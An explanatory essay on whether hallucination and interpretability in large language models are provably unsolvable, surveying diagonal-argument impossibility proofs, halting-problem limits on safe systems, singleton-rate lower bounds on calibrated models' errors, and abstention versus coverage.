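# Are hallucination and interpretability unsolvable? Mathematical limits, and problems that need philosophical or institutional progress

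## Kinds of unsolved problem

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting a likely next word, one word at a time. Every generation so far has had two faults. The models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination, and nobody can fully explain, in terms people can follow, how a model arrives at a particular output. The field of interpretability tries to supply such explanations. Over the past few years, computer scientists have published proofs that appear to make both faults permanent. Whether they do depends on what each proof rules out and what it assumes. Many other problems in AI remain unsolved even though nobody has proved them unsolvable.

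OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when its researchers asked a widely used chatbot when their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai was born, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. What would have to change for a chatbot never to make this kind of error?

Three remedies could keep a chatbot from getting a person's birthday wrong, and each meets a different kind of obstacle. More training text might help if it contains the date, but many people's birthdays appear in public once or not at all. A chatbot with a search engine can look the date up, unless nobody has published it. If neither works, the chatbot could answer "I don't know", but it would have to do so for every person whose birthday it lacks while still giving Einstein's.

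### The basic terms

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. For example, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what the letters PGGB stand for. The answers, all wrong, were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" from ChatGPT, the name of an investment fund from Claude, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy" from DeepSeek.

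Any of the three could have abstained, for example by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context, instead of making a definite claim. Abstaining reduces coverage, the set of questions to which a system gives a definite answer. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but it has no coverage. So the claim that developers can or cannot eliminate hallucination means little until someone specifies how much coverage the system has to keep.

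Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often the outcomes occur. The usual example, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Calibration is weaker than knowledge, since a forecaster who gives the year's average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but close to useless.

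A language model's probabilities can be well calibrated while its statements are mostly false, because a chatbot's reader sees only a sentence and not the probabilities behind it. Suppose a model has no information about somebody's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, which is perfectly calibrated. If the program then picks one date and prints it as fact, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Pretrained models, trained only to predict the next word, tend to be calibrated in roughly this sense, though later training shapes their behaviour further.

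Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its outputs, in terms people can understand. Developers can inspect every part of their own model. Timothy Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, so in principle its workings are open to exact analysis. In practice, the network has millions or even trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) inside many layers of nonlinear functions. An engineer could print an exact record of every multiplication that led to a wrong birthday, but it would not help anyone understand the error. A usable explanation has to be much shorter, so it may leave something out. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what the model does. A completely faithful explanation would specify the model's behaviour on every input.

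### Five reasons why a problem stays unsolved

Some problems are unsolved only because nobody has found a method yet. The common cold has no cure, but no theorem shows that one is impossible, and people would recognise a cure because patients who took it would get better. More research is the sensible response to such problems, though no one can promise when it will succeed.

A proof may also rule the goal out. If you cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, you cannot cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. If you remove one black square and one white square instead, a covering always exists. An impossibility theorem similarly proves that no method meets a precisely stated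 goal under stated assumptions. A small change to the goal or the assumptions can make the goal achievable.

The best-known case in computing is Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops or runs for ever. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) applies the argument to AI. It defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, though it may abstain. Suppose such a system has to say which programs always stop. In the simplest version, it always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program that runs the system on the program's own text. If the system answers "this stops", the program loops for ever, and on any other answer it stops at once. A safe system cannot answer "this stops", because the program would then loop and the answer would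 be false. It must therefore give some other answer, so the program stops. Anyone who accepts that the system is safe can follow this proof and be certain that the program stops, but the system itself can only abstain.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be safe, accepted as safe, and able to solve every problem that a human can provably solve. The result depends on strict definitions that use terms like "never" and "every", and they say that looser, practical notions of safety may avoid it. But they found a similar limit when they required only that the system give calibrated probabilities that a program will stop.

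Results like these are worst-case results, which concern the hardest possible input and leave open how often such inputs occur. Turing's theorem, for example, does not prevent software tools from proving that particular, ordinary programs stop, and they do so every day. A typical-case claim concerns a rate, such as the share of wrong answers among questions drawn from a stated population. Kalai and colleagues make claims of this type about birthdays and similar facts. Neither type of claim can replace the other. Someone with routine questions may never meet the input that a worst-case proof constructs, but a designer who expects attackers has more reason to worry, because attackers can search for it. A low average error rate does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

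Other problems are intractable, which means they have a solution but the computation needed to find it grows beyond any practical limit. A courier with 20 stops who wants the shortest route could compare every order of visiting them. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 77 years. One more stop raises that to about 1,600 years. Better methods are much faster, and route-planning software finds good routes quickly, but every known method that guarantees the shortest route on every map becomes impractically slow as the number of stops grows. For intractable problems, it is often better to accept a good answer than to insist on the best one.

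A problem is philosophical if it stays open because people have no agreed test for an answer, so more data will not settle it. Supporters, for example, can agree on every goal and trophy in the record books and still argue about who was the greatest footballer of all time. Nguyen describes much the same pattern in the dispute over whether language models "understand" language. People who judge by performance tend to say yes, and people who think understanding requires some connection to perception and action tend to say no, often without disagreeing about the facts.

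The last reason is that no institution has acted. For years phone makers sold chargers that did not fit one another's phones. Engineers knew how to make a common plug, but no rule required manufacturers to use one until the European Union made USB-C compulsory for new phones at the end of 2024. Institutional problems already have workable answers, but putting them into practice takes rules, incentives or bodies that do not yet exist or do not function.

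### Trans-science and wicked problems

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. His leading example was the effect of low doses of radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect shrinks in proportion to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies then accepted for groups of the public, should raise the rate by 0.5 per cent. This question is clear and presumably has an answer, but testing it directly would take about eight billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, or 195 million at 60 per cent, so nobody will run the experiment.

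Weinberg also applied the term to the behaviour of individual people, which he thought too variable to predict with anything like the precision of physics, and to the choice between branches of research, which depends on values. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, called for a distinction between questions that the institutions of science can never answer and those they cannot answer at present. The objection is fair, because the obstacle to an experiment on eight billion mice is expense, whereas the choice between physics and biology would stay contentious however much money was available.

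Weinberg adds an account of who should act when science cannot answer a question. He wanted scientists to answer whatever they could and say openly where their competence ended. He left the rest to politics, or to formal hearings at which opposing experts argue before a board. He also noticed that people can sometimes change the technology so that the answer matters less. Engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of what the original standards allowed, which made the dispute over the exact harm of the permitted dose much less important. Having a chatbot look up birthdays in a register instead of recalling them is a similar change.

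*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) is about problems that, unlike Weinberg's mouse question, are not well posed. Rittel and Webber called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" ones that science has learned to handle. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively. A society whose members want different things has no undisputed public good or objective definition of equity to check a policy against, so a policy is never simply correct or false.

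Rittel and Webber thought the search for a scientific basis for social policy was bound to fail, but their reasons don't support so strong a claim. A city can count the houses that each motorway route would destroy, even though it can't calculate which route is fair. They also accepted that it makes sense to talk about optimal solutions if "severe qualifications are imposed first". AI researchers routinely impose such qualifications. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, turns the vague wish for a truthful model into a useful number, but somebody has to decide what that number leaves out.

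### One label, several problems

In everyday use, "hallucination" covers almost any wrong answer from a chatbot. From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were usually right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, but the mistakes had little in common. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini, asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year, answered 12,210. It had correctly subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the total of 14,526 up to 1 August, but that total included 1 August itself, which was outside the period.

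Stale information can be remedied by consulting a current source, and Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, called on AI companies to make their models do so for facts that change. But a published correction is not always enough. In a separate analysis, Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave false claims even after it had published articles on them. Miscounting the boats is a reasoning error that better methods may well fix. Kalai's birthday is a different problem, because no training method can extract a date from text that does not contain it. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, a minimum error rate for pretrained models. A model can still abstain, but most of the popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining, so part of the remedy lies with the people who run the benchmarks.

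Another unsolved problem is deciding what counts as a hallucination. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* reports that no widely accepted metric or dataset captures everything called hallucination. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by reasoning about an abstract set of errors without specifying exactly which errors belong to it.

The word "hallucination" covers so much that statements about it can sound contradictory and both be true. OpenAI holds that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, because some real questions are unanswerable, but also that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible because a model can avoid asserting falsehoods without answering every question correctly.

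Anyone who hears that a problem in AI is unsolvable can therefore ask which goal has been proved impossible or has not yet been met, what assumptions the claim depends on, what weaker goal remains, and who would have to act. In the birthday example, the goal is a definite and correct answer about every person. The claim assumes that the date is missing from the training text and that the model has nowhere else to look. The weaker goal that remains is to give the correct date when the model has it and abstain when it does not, which means answering fewer questions. Engineers would have to connect models to reliable sources, and the people who score benchmarks would have to stop giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong date.

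## The proof that every computable model must sometimes be wrong

Some wrong answers come from missing information, such as birthdays that appear nowhere in a model's training text. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that a model could not be right about everything even if a developer removed this cause by giving it unlimited training examples, all of them true, and as much training time as it needed. The proof holds for every model design, training method and prompt wording.

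### Models and truths as functions

A formal proof needs an exact definition of a wrong answer, and nobody has one for ordinary language. Xu and colleagues therefore use a simplified setting in which a language model is a function that takes one text as input and returns one text as output. The function must be computable, which means that some program can calculate its output and finish on every input. A real chatbot fits this description if it always picks its most likely next word instead of choosing at random.

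The truth is also a function, which assigns exactly one correct answer to each question. During training, the model receives correct question-answer pairs one at a time, for as long as the developer likes. Each pair puts the model into a new state, and each state is a function from questions to answers.

In this world, a model hallucinates if every state it passes through gives a wrong answer to at least one question. This definition is broader than the usual one because the wrong answer need not be plausible or confident. An answer with a stray comma counts as wrong, and so, strictly, does "I don't know" when the correct answer is 17. The problem is whether a single training procedure can eventually bring the model to a state with no wrong answers, whatever the correct answers are.

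### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The method works on a table, such as this small one, in which three models answer three questions, each with a whole number as its answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 3 | 7 |
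| Model B | 5 | **2** | 7 |
| Model C | 5 | 3 | **6** |
| A truth that every model gets wrong once | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| A truth that every model gets wrong from some question onwards | 5 | 4 | 8 |

We can construct a set of correct answers that no model fully matches by adding one to each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold. Model A answers 4 to question 1, so we set the correct answer to 5. Model B answers 2 to question 2, so we set it to 3. Model C answers 6 to question 3, so we set it to 7. Each model is now right about two questions and wrong about one.

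A fourth model that answered 5, 3 and 7 would get all three questions right. But it would add a fourth row to the table, and we could then choose a correct answer to a fourth question that differs from the model's. The real table has infinitely many rows and columns, so there is such a question for every model.

More training doesn't help either, because Xu and colleagues give every state of every model, trained or untrained, its own row in the table. They start with the first model untrained, then take the second model untrained, the first model after one example, the third model untrained, and so on in a zigzag that eventually reaches every state. The truth they construct is computable, because a program can find the correct answer to question 500 by running the state in row 500 on that question and changing the answer.

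Turing's halting problem fits the same kind of table. Each program has a row, the text of each program has a column, and each cell records whether the row's program stops when it receives the column's text. If some program could fill in every cell correctly, a contrary program, like the one that forces a safe system to abstain, could use it to do the opposite of each diagonal entry. Given a program's text, it would run forever if that program stops on its own text, and stop otherwise. But the contrary program has a row too, and its own diagonal entry would be wrong, so no program can fill in every cell correctly.

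### Three theorems and a corollary

The first theorem covers any list of models that a program can generate. For each such list, a computable function can define the correct answers so that every model gives at least one wrong answer at every stage of its training. According to Xu and colleagues, all existing language models belong on one such list, because their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

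The second theorem raises the number of errors from one, which might seem harmless, to infinity. The last row of the table shows how. The correct answer to question 1 has to differ only from model A's answer, the answer to question 2 from those of A and B, and the answer to question 3 from those of all three models. Adding one to the largest of those answers for each question gives 5, 4 and 8. In the infinite table, the model in row 500 is wrong about question 500 and every question after it.

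The third theorem extends both results to any computable model. No program can list all such models, so the first theorem cannot cover them together. But both earlier theorems apply to a list of one, so for each model there is a computable truth that it gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. There is no single computable truth that every model gets wrong, because the program that computes it would itself count as a model and would never be wrong.

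The proof also applies to self-correction. Developers often ask a model to reason in steps or check its own draft before answering, but the model and its checking routine together are still a computable function, so they must err for some possible truth. The same is true of several models that vote on an answer. Such methods can make errors rarer, as Xu and colleagues expect, but they cannot eliminate errors for every possible truth. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, describes a related argument by Banerjee and colleagues, who reduce the detection of a model's own hallucinations to the halting problem.

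Xu and colleagues exempt systems that consult outside sources because these systems don't learn about the truth only from training examples. The exemption makes sense for a register of births, but less so for a calculator, which they also mention. A model with a calculator attached is just a larger program with its own row in the table.

The paper's appendix also contains a positive theorem. If a program can generate the list of possible truths, and that list is fixed before the model is chosen, then some model can learn any truth on the list perfectly from a finite number of examples. The classic method, which goes back to E. Mark Gold's work in the 1960s, is to choose the first candidate on the list that agrees with every example so far. Each wrong candidate listed before the right one eventually conflicts with an example. Whether error is avoidable therefore depends on which is fixed first,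 because for any model chosen in advance, there is some truth that it gets wrong.

### From the formal world to real questions

Xu and colleagues move quickly from their proof to real chatbots, arguing that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world because the formal world is part of it. This is correct if it means that no model would answer every possible question correctly under every possible set of true answers. Readers are likely to take it as a claim about the questions people put to chatbots, but the proof does not support that claim.

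The difficulty is that the proof constructs the truth by altering the models' own answers, whereas a person's date of birth does not depend on what a chatbot prints. If everyday facts resembled the truth in the second theorem, the model in row 500 would be wrong about everything from question 500 onwards, and so would be useless.

A more natural-looking example in the paper concerns orderings, such as a ranking of songs. The model is given the correct order of every pair among the songs so far and must then predict which of two new songs ranks lower. Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is a ranking on which it gets each new pair wrong, however many pairs it has seen. But the proof constructs that ranking by placing each new pair in the opposite order to the model's guess, which is not how listeners' votes would produce a ranking.

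Some questions that a computable model can't always answer correctly were not contrived to defeat it, such as whether a given program stops or whether one statement of formal logic follows from another. The answers don't depend on any language model. A computable model that must answer yes or no to every question of either kind will get some wrong. This is a worst-case result, and it leaves open whether the errors would fall on questions that anyone cares about.

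Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, adds three objections to the formal set-up. The first is that real prompts have a maximum length, so only finitely many exist, and with enough data a model could in principle memorise an answer to each. He is right, but there are so many possible prompts that the problem would still be intractable, even if not impossible. The second is that many questions have more than one correct answer. This is easy to repair, since the truth in the table could accept every answer to question 1 except model A's. The third, that "I don't know" should not count as an error, is more serious, because a model could then avoid a wrong answer by abstaining, which the table does not allow for.

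The experiments in the paper do little to connect the theorems with practice. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues asked five models from the Llama and GPT families to list every text of a given length made of the letters a and b. All five failed at length 7 in each of three attempts. The list doubles with every extra letter, so any model whose running time is limited in the way described above must fail at some length. At length 7, though, the list has only 128 entries and 896 characters, which is well within what these models could print. A few lines of code can produce it at once, although the prompt told the models not to reply with a script. All five also failed to identify the fifth character of a 256-character text, a task the paper classes as learnable. The diagonal argument does not explain these failures, which were weaknesses of particular models that are now old.

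### Making the errors rare

How often a model errs in use depends on how often people ask the questions it gets wrong. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) take up this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, partly because journalists and an online encyclopedia had cited the diagonal proofs as a fundamental limit of language models. They strengthen the negative result by constructing a single truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often, though such a truth cannot itself be computable, for the reason given above. They then prove that the share of wrong answers can still be as small as anyone likes.

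The two results are compatible because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose that question 1 accounts for half of everything people ask, question 2 for a quarter, question 3 for an eighth, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but its users would see one only about once in a million queries.

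Suzuki and colleagues give each question a set of acceptable answers and count any other answer as a hallucination. Their theorem holds whichever answers are acceptable, even if no program can compute them, and whatever mix of questions people ask. It requires a large enough independent random sample of training questions from the same mix that users will ask, and every training answer must be acceptable. Some sample size is always sufficient, but developers can work it out in advance only if they know a guaranteed minimum share of questions that are at most 10 characters long, at most 20, and so on.

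The proof uses a very simple training method. The model stores the examples, repeats the stored answer when a question recurs, and returns an empty text otherwise. The developer picks a length that few questions exceed, then collects examples until they probably include nearly all the shorter questions that people ask with any frequency. The remaining errors come from long questions and very rare short ones.

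This takes an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible texts of exactly 20 characters, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with length. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case unless it relies on some regularity in the questions and answers. They do not claim that real models need this much data, since real language is full of regularities. Their proof does show, as they intended, that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people meet in practice. Because errors can become rare whatever the correct answers are, frequent errors must come from the data or the algorithm.

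Models can still make many errors, because these conditions are hard to meet. Bowen Xu points out that the future need not resemble the past, so a sample of past questions and answers may be a poor guide to future ones. A low average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one subject. One wrong answer in a million is negligible overall, but if all the wrong answers are about one rare disease, they matter to a patient who has it. The proof also requires far more data than anyone uses to train a model. For training sets of realistic size, there are statistical lower bounds on error, which give a rate, unlike the diagonal argument.

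### Error rates that never reach zero

Other theorists have asked how often errors occur when the truth is still chosen to be as difficult as possible. They use a model called language generation in the limit, which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. An adversary secretly picks a "language", here any infinite set of texts, from a collection that the algorithm knows. At each step the adversary reveals one more text from the language, and the algorithm must reply with a text from the language that the adversary has not yet revealed. Any other reply is an error.

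Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some algorithm makes only finitely many errors if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The collection of all languages that programs can recognise is countable, because programs themselves are countable. But the algorithm may be unable to detect when it has made its last error.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, turn to uncountable collections. They allow an algorithm to keep making errors forever and limit only the long-run share of steps with errors. For every error rate above zero, up to and including 100 per cent, they construct a collection for which some algorithm achieves that rate and none achieves a lower one.

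A short example produces a rate of 100 per cent. Let the collection contain every infinite set of whole numbers. The adversary reveals 1. If the algorithm replies 2, the adversary reveals 3, and if the algorithm then replies 10, the adversary reveals 11. Each number the adversary reveals is larger than everything either side has mentioned, so the set never includes a number the algorithm offered. As in the diagonal argument, the truth is chosen in response to the algorithm's answers.

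At the other end of the scale, Panigrahi and colleagues describe a collection of languages for which the errors never stop, although their rate falls to zero. The texts are arranged in a tree of boxes, with one box at the top and two below each box. The top box holds one text, each box on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. A language consists of all the texts in the boxes along one endless path down the tree. Once the adversary has revealed a text from a box, the algorithm can safely offer the others in it. The adversary can force an error only by revealing the last text in a box, because the algorithm must then guess which of the two boxes below comes next, and the adversary picks the other one. If the adversary works down the path in order, the first 100 boxes take 5,050 steps and produce at most 100 errors, or 2 per cent. The first 1,000 boxes take 500,500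 steps and produce at most 1,000 errors, or 0.2 per cent.

None of this predicts the error rate of a chatbot. The permanent errors arise only for uncountable collections of languages, and only against an adversary who picks the worst language available. The theorems do distinguish whether errors ever stop from how frequent they are. Panigrahi and colleagues also noticed that an algorithm can lower its error rate by repeating correct texts more often than incorrect ones, so they proved a second set of theorems for algorithms that are not allowed to repeat texts. They also measured the share of the language that an algorithm ever produces. For one of their collections, that share is zero in the limit, however many errors the algorithm may make.

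### Abstention and coverage

A system can also keep its errors down by declining to answer. Xu and colleagues write in a side note that as soon as a model answers one question outside its training examples, that answer is wrong under some possible ground truth. This is correct, but it applies equally to a weather forecast or any other claim about something not yet observed.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, reaches a more informative result by holding the correct answers fixed. He considers yes-or-no questions and defines a hallucination as a wrong "yes" or "no". If no program can compute all the correct answers, as with the halting problem, then any program that always says yes or no must be wrong somewhere, since otherwise it would compute them all. Imamura treats this as well known and asks what changes when the program can also abstain.

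He needs two properties. A system is sound if every "yes" or "no" it gives is correct. It covers a set of questions if it answers each one "yes" or "no". The interesting problem is how much a sound system can cover.

The proof uses two groups of questions. The correct answer is "yes" to every question in one group and "no" to every question in the other. A separator is any rule that sorts the two groups correctly, whatever it does with other questions. The pair is computably inseparable if no program that always finishes is a separator. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that such pairs exist. Imamura observes that a sound system covering both groups would be a separator, because its "yes" answers would include all of one group and none of the other. So no computable system that always responds can be sound and also cover both groups of an inseparable pair.

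A standard kind of example shows why abstaining doesn't help. Some programs, when given their own text as input, print "left" and stop. Others print "right" and stop, and the rest do something else or run forever. Suppose a system always responds, answers "left" for every program of the first kind and "right" for every program of the second, and may abstain on the rest. A programmer can then write a program that passes its input to the system, prints "right" if the system answers "left", and prints "left" if the system answers "right" or abstains. When this program is given its own text, the system is wrong if it answers "left" or "right". If the system abstains, the program prints "left", so the system should have answered "left".

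Imamura gives an example from mathematics. In any consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, with both addition and multiplication, the provable statements and the refutable statements form a computably inseparable pair, even though every statement in either group has a proof that settles it. A program could go through all possible proofs in order and would eventually settle any of these statements. But some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, and on those the search would never end. A program that must always respond therefore has to give up at some point, and any computable rule for giving up will stop the search too early on some statements that do have a proof or refutation. If the designer insists on soundness, the system will abstain on some questions that it could have settled with more time.

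Some fields of mathematics don't have this problem. Presburger arithmetic covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication. It can express, for instance, that every number is even or odd. Around 1930 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory is decidable, which means that a program can determine whether any given statement is provable. Because that program separates the provable statements from the refutable ones, a sound system can in principle answer them all. Alfred Tarski proved that the elementary algebra of the real numbers is also decidable. Imamura adds that the existence of such a program does not show whether a deployed language model will get the answers right.

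Presburger arithmetic is decidable, but it is intractable in the worst case. Xu and colleagues list it among the problems where language models are prone to hallucinate, because the time needed to decide the hardest statements of length n grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)), for some positive constant c. If c were 0.1, a statement of 100 symbols could require about 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits. A model with a limited running time would have to abstain on the hardest statements or risk being wrong, though it could still handle many short ones.

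Panigrahy and Sharan, whose self-referring program forces a safe system to abstain, conclude that under their strict definitions a system can have at most two of safety, trust and general intelligence. Trust means assuming that the system is safe, and without that assumption a person has no proof that the program stops either. For this reason they do not claim that humans reason better than machines in general. Retraining the system to recognise the program doesn't remove the limit, because there is another such program on which the retrained system must abstain. They also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of T steps, there is a program that does not stop within T steps. Anyone who trusts the system can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. All these programs work by calling the system that has to judge them. Ordinary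 software rarely does this, although Panigrahy and Sharan think such calls may become plausible as AI systems take on more general work.

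## Errors on facts that appear once in the training data

People ask chatbots about a local councillor's birthday or the title of somebody's dissertation more often than about a program that calls the chatbot itself, and models get the birthdays and titles wrong for a different reason. A pretrained model will make errors on such facts even if every sentence in its training text is true, and a developer could estimate the minimum error rate by counting the facts that appear only once in that text.

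*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) starts by distinguishing predicting text, which is the only thing pretraining rewards, from generating it. Its example is a sentence saying that a woman had a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that predicts the next word can usefully suggest both "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna". But if the same program generates such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false, because they combine a person, a dish, a place and a day that never occurred together.

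Kalai and Vempala call a fact arbitrary if nobody can work it out from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary because it follows from a rule, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong. Their assumptions favor the model. The training documents contain no errors and at most one arbitrary fact each, the world never changes, and users never give misleading prompts. They count any arbitrary statement the model produces that is not a fact as a hallucination, however confident it sounds.

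Kalai and Vempala prove that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among the whole statements it produces with a given probability, the average frequency in real text matches that probability. Calibration of single words would not be enough to force hallucination. Older programs that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, but they wrote mostly gibberish, which is too incoherent to count as hallucination.

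The 2024 bound is weak when there are few false alternatives. At 99 per cent confidence, one of its correction terms is 300 times the ratio of true statements to false ones. This ratio is tiny for lunches. But each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the correction for birthdays is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the bound is uninformative unless more than 82 per cent of the facts appear once. The 2026 *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues gives a much tighter bound, which also covers questions and "I don't know" answers.

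### Using a language model to judge statements

The newer proof connects writing with a task that looks easier, labeling statements as valid or invalid. Half the statements are true and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a statement valid if that probability is greater than one divided by the number of possible errors, which for a birthday is 1/364.

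The model in the earlier example has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold, so the judge rejects every date. It is right about all the false statements and wrong about all the true ones, a misclassification rate of 50 per cent. When the same model writes a birthday for this person, it is wrong 364 times out of 365, about twice the misclassification rate.

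The general argument treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately. The first is accepting a false date, which happens only if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. The model will then write the date at least that often when asked. In the stack, the same date has a probability of only half of 1/364, because the false statements make up half the stack and are equally common. The model therefore writes falsehoods of this type at least twice as often as they occur in the stack.

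Suppose instead that the judge rejects true statements that make up 15 per cent of the stack. True statements fill half the stack, so 30 per cent of the training text must lie below the threshold. If the model is calibrated, about 30 per cent of what it writes also lies below the threshold. A birthday question has only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and below the threshold each has a probability of at most 1/364, so nearly all of that 30 per cent is false.

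Adding the two parts gives the result:

rate of false output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

If questions have different numbers of answers, the formula uses the largest number of valid answers and the smallest number of wrong ones. Miscalibration is the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. An auditor could estimate this gap by sampling the training text and the model's output.

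Pretraining tends to close the gap because it adjusts a model's parameters to give the training text a higher probability. If a model gave too much total probability to responses above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would improve its training score. Kalai and colleagues show that the size of the gap equals the rate at which the score changes with this factor, so the gap is zero once no such scaling can improve the score. The argument holds whether or not the model writes one word at a time, and for any network design.

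### Estimating what the training text leaves out

To quantify this for birthdays, we need to know how often someone will ask the model about a person whose birthday is not in its training data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate such quantities, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

If a collector catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she caught only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a new species is 20 in 100. If the 100 butterflies are put in a random order, the last one is new to the collection only if no other butterfly in the catch shares its species, which is true of 20 of them. The next butterfly is in almost the same position, except that it follows 100 butterflies instead of 99. The true chance that it belongs to a new species is called the missing mass, and on average Turing's estimate is too high by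 no more than one divided by the number of butterflies caught.

If 20 per cent of a model's training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the training text, about 20 per cent of new examples from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues call the first percentage the singleton rate. The rate is a share of examples, not of people. If Einstein's birthday appears 80 times and 20 other people's appear once each, the rate is 20 per cent, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once.

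A model could in principle memorise every fact that appears once in its training data, so errors on those facts are avoidable. The unavoidable errors come from facts the model has not seen at all, and the number of facts seen once can be used to estimate how many unseen facts there are.

The theorem assumes that every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". Because nothing in the training text depends on an unseen person's birthday, the proof can treat the date as if it were drawn after training. The judge's expected misclassification rate for that person is then exactly one half, whichever dates it accepts. Doubling that rate gives an error rate of about 100 per cent on unseen people, and Turing's estimate approximates how often they come up.

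### The birthday example in numbers

The full statement, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

Here N is the number of training examples, ln N is its natural logarithm, and W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Any false answer counts as a hallucination, whether or not the model sounds confident.

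Suppose a model sees 100 million examples about birthdays and the singleton rate is 20 per cent, the figure Kalai and colleagues use as an illustration. With 364 wrong dates, the first correction is 2/364, or 0.55 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.42, so the second correction is 145.5 divided by 10,000, or 1.46 points. The model must then give a false date in at least 18.0 per cent of its answers if its miscalibration is zero, or at least 17.0 per cent if its miscalibration is one point.

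The theorem also gives an upper bound on the hallucination rate of one efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm. Again with a probability of at least 99 per cent, that rate is no higher than the singleton rate, minus the singleton rate divided by 365, plus 13/√N. For 100 million examples, that is 20 − 0.05 + 0.13, or about 20.1 per cent. The table gives both bounds for other sample sizes, with the same singleton rate and no miscalibration.

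| Training examples | Correction for sample size (points) | Minimum for any calibrated model | Maximum for the best known algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | No information | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 19.3% | 20.0% |

A common summary is that a model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthdays if 20 per cent of them appear once in the training data. This is therefore an approximation for very large samples. The theorem gives only a weak lower bound when the sample is small. As the sample grows, the lower and upper bounds become close, so no one can prove a much higher minimum error rate without adding assumptions.

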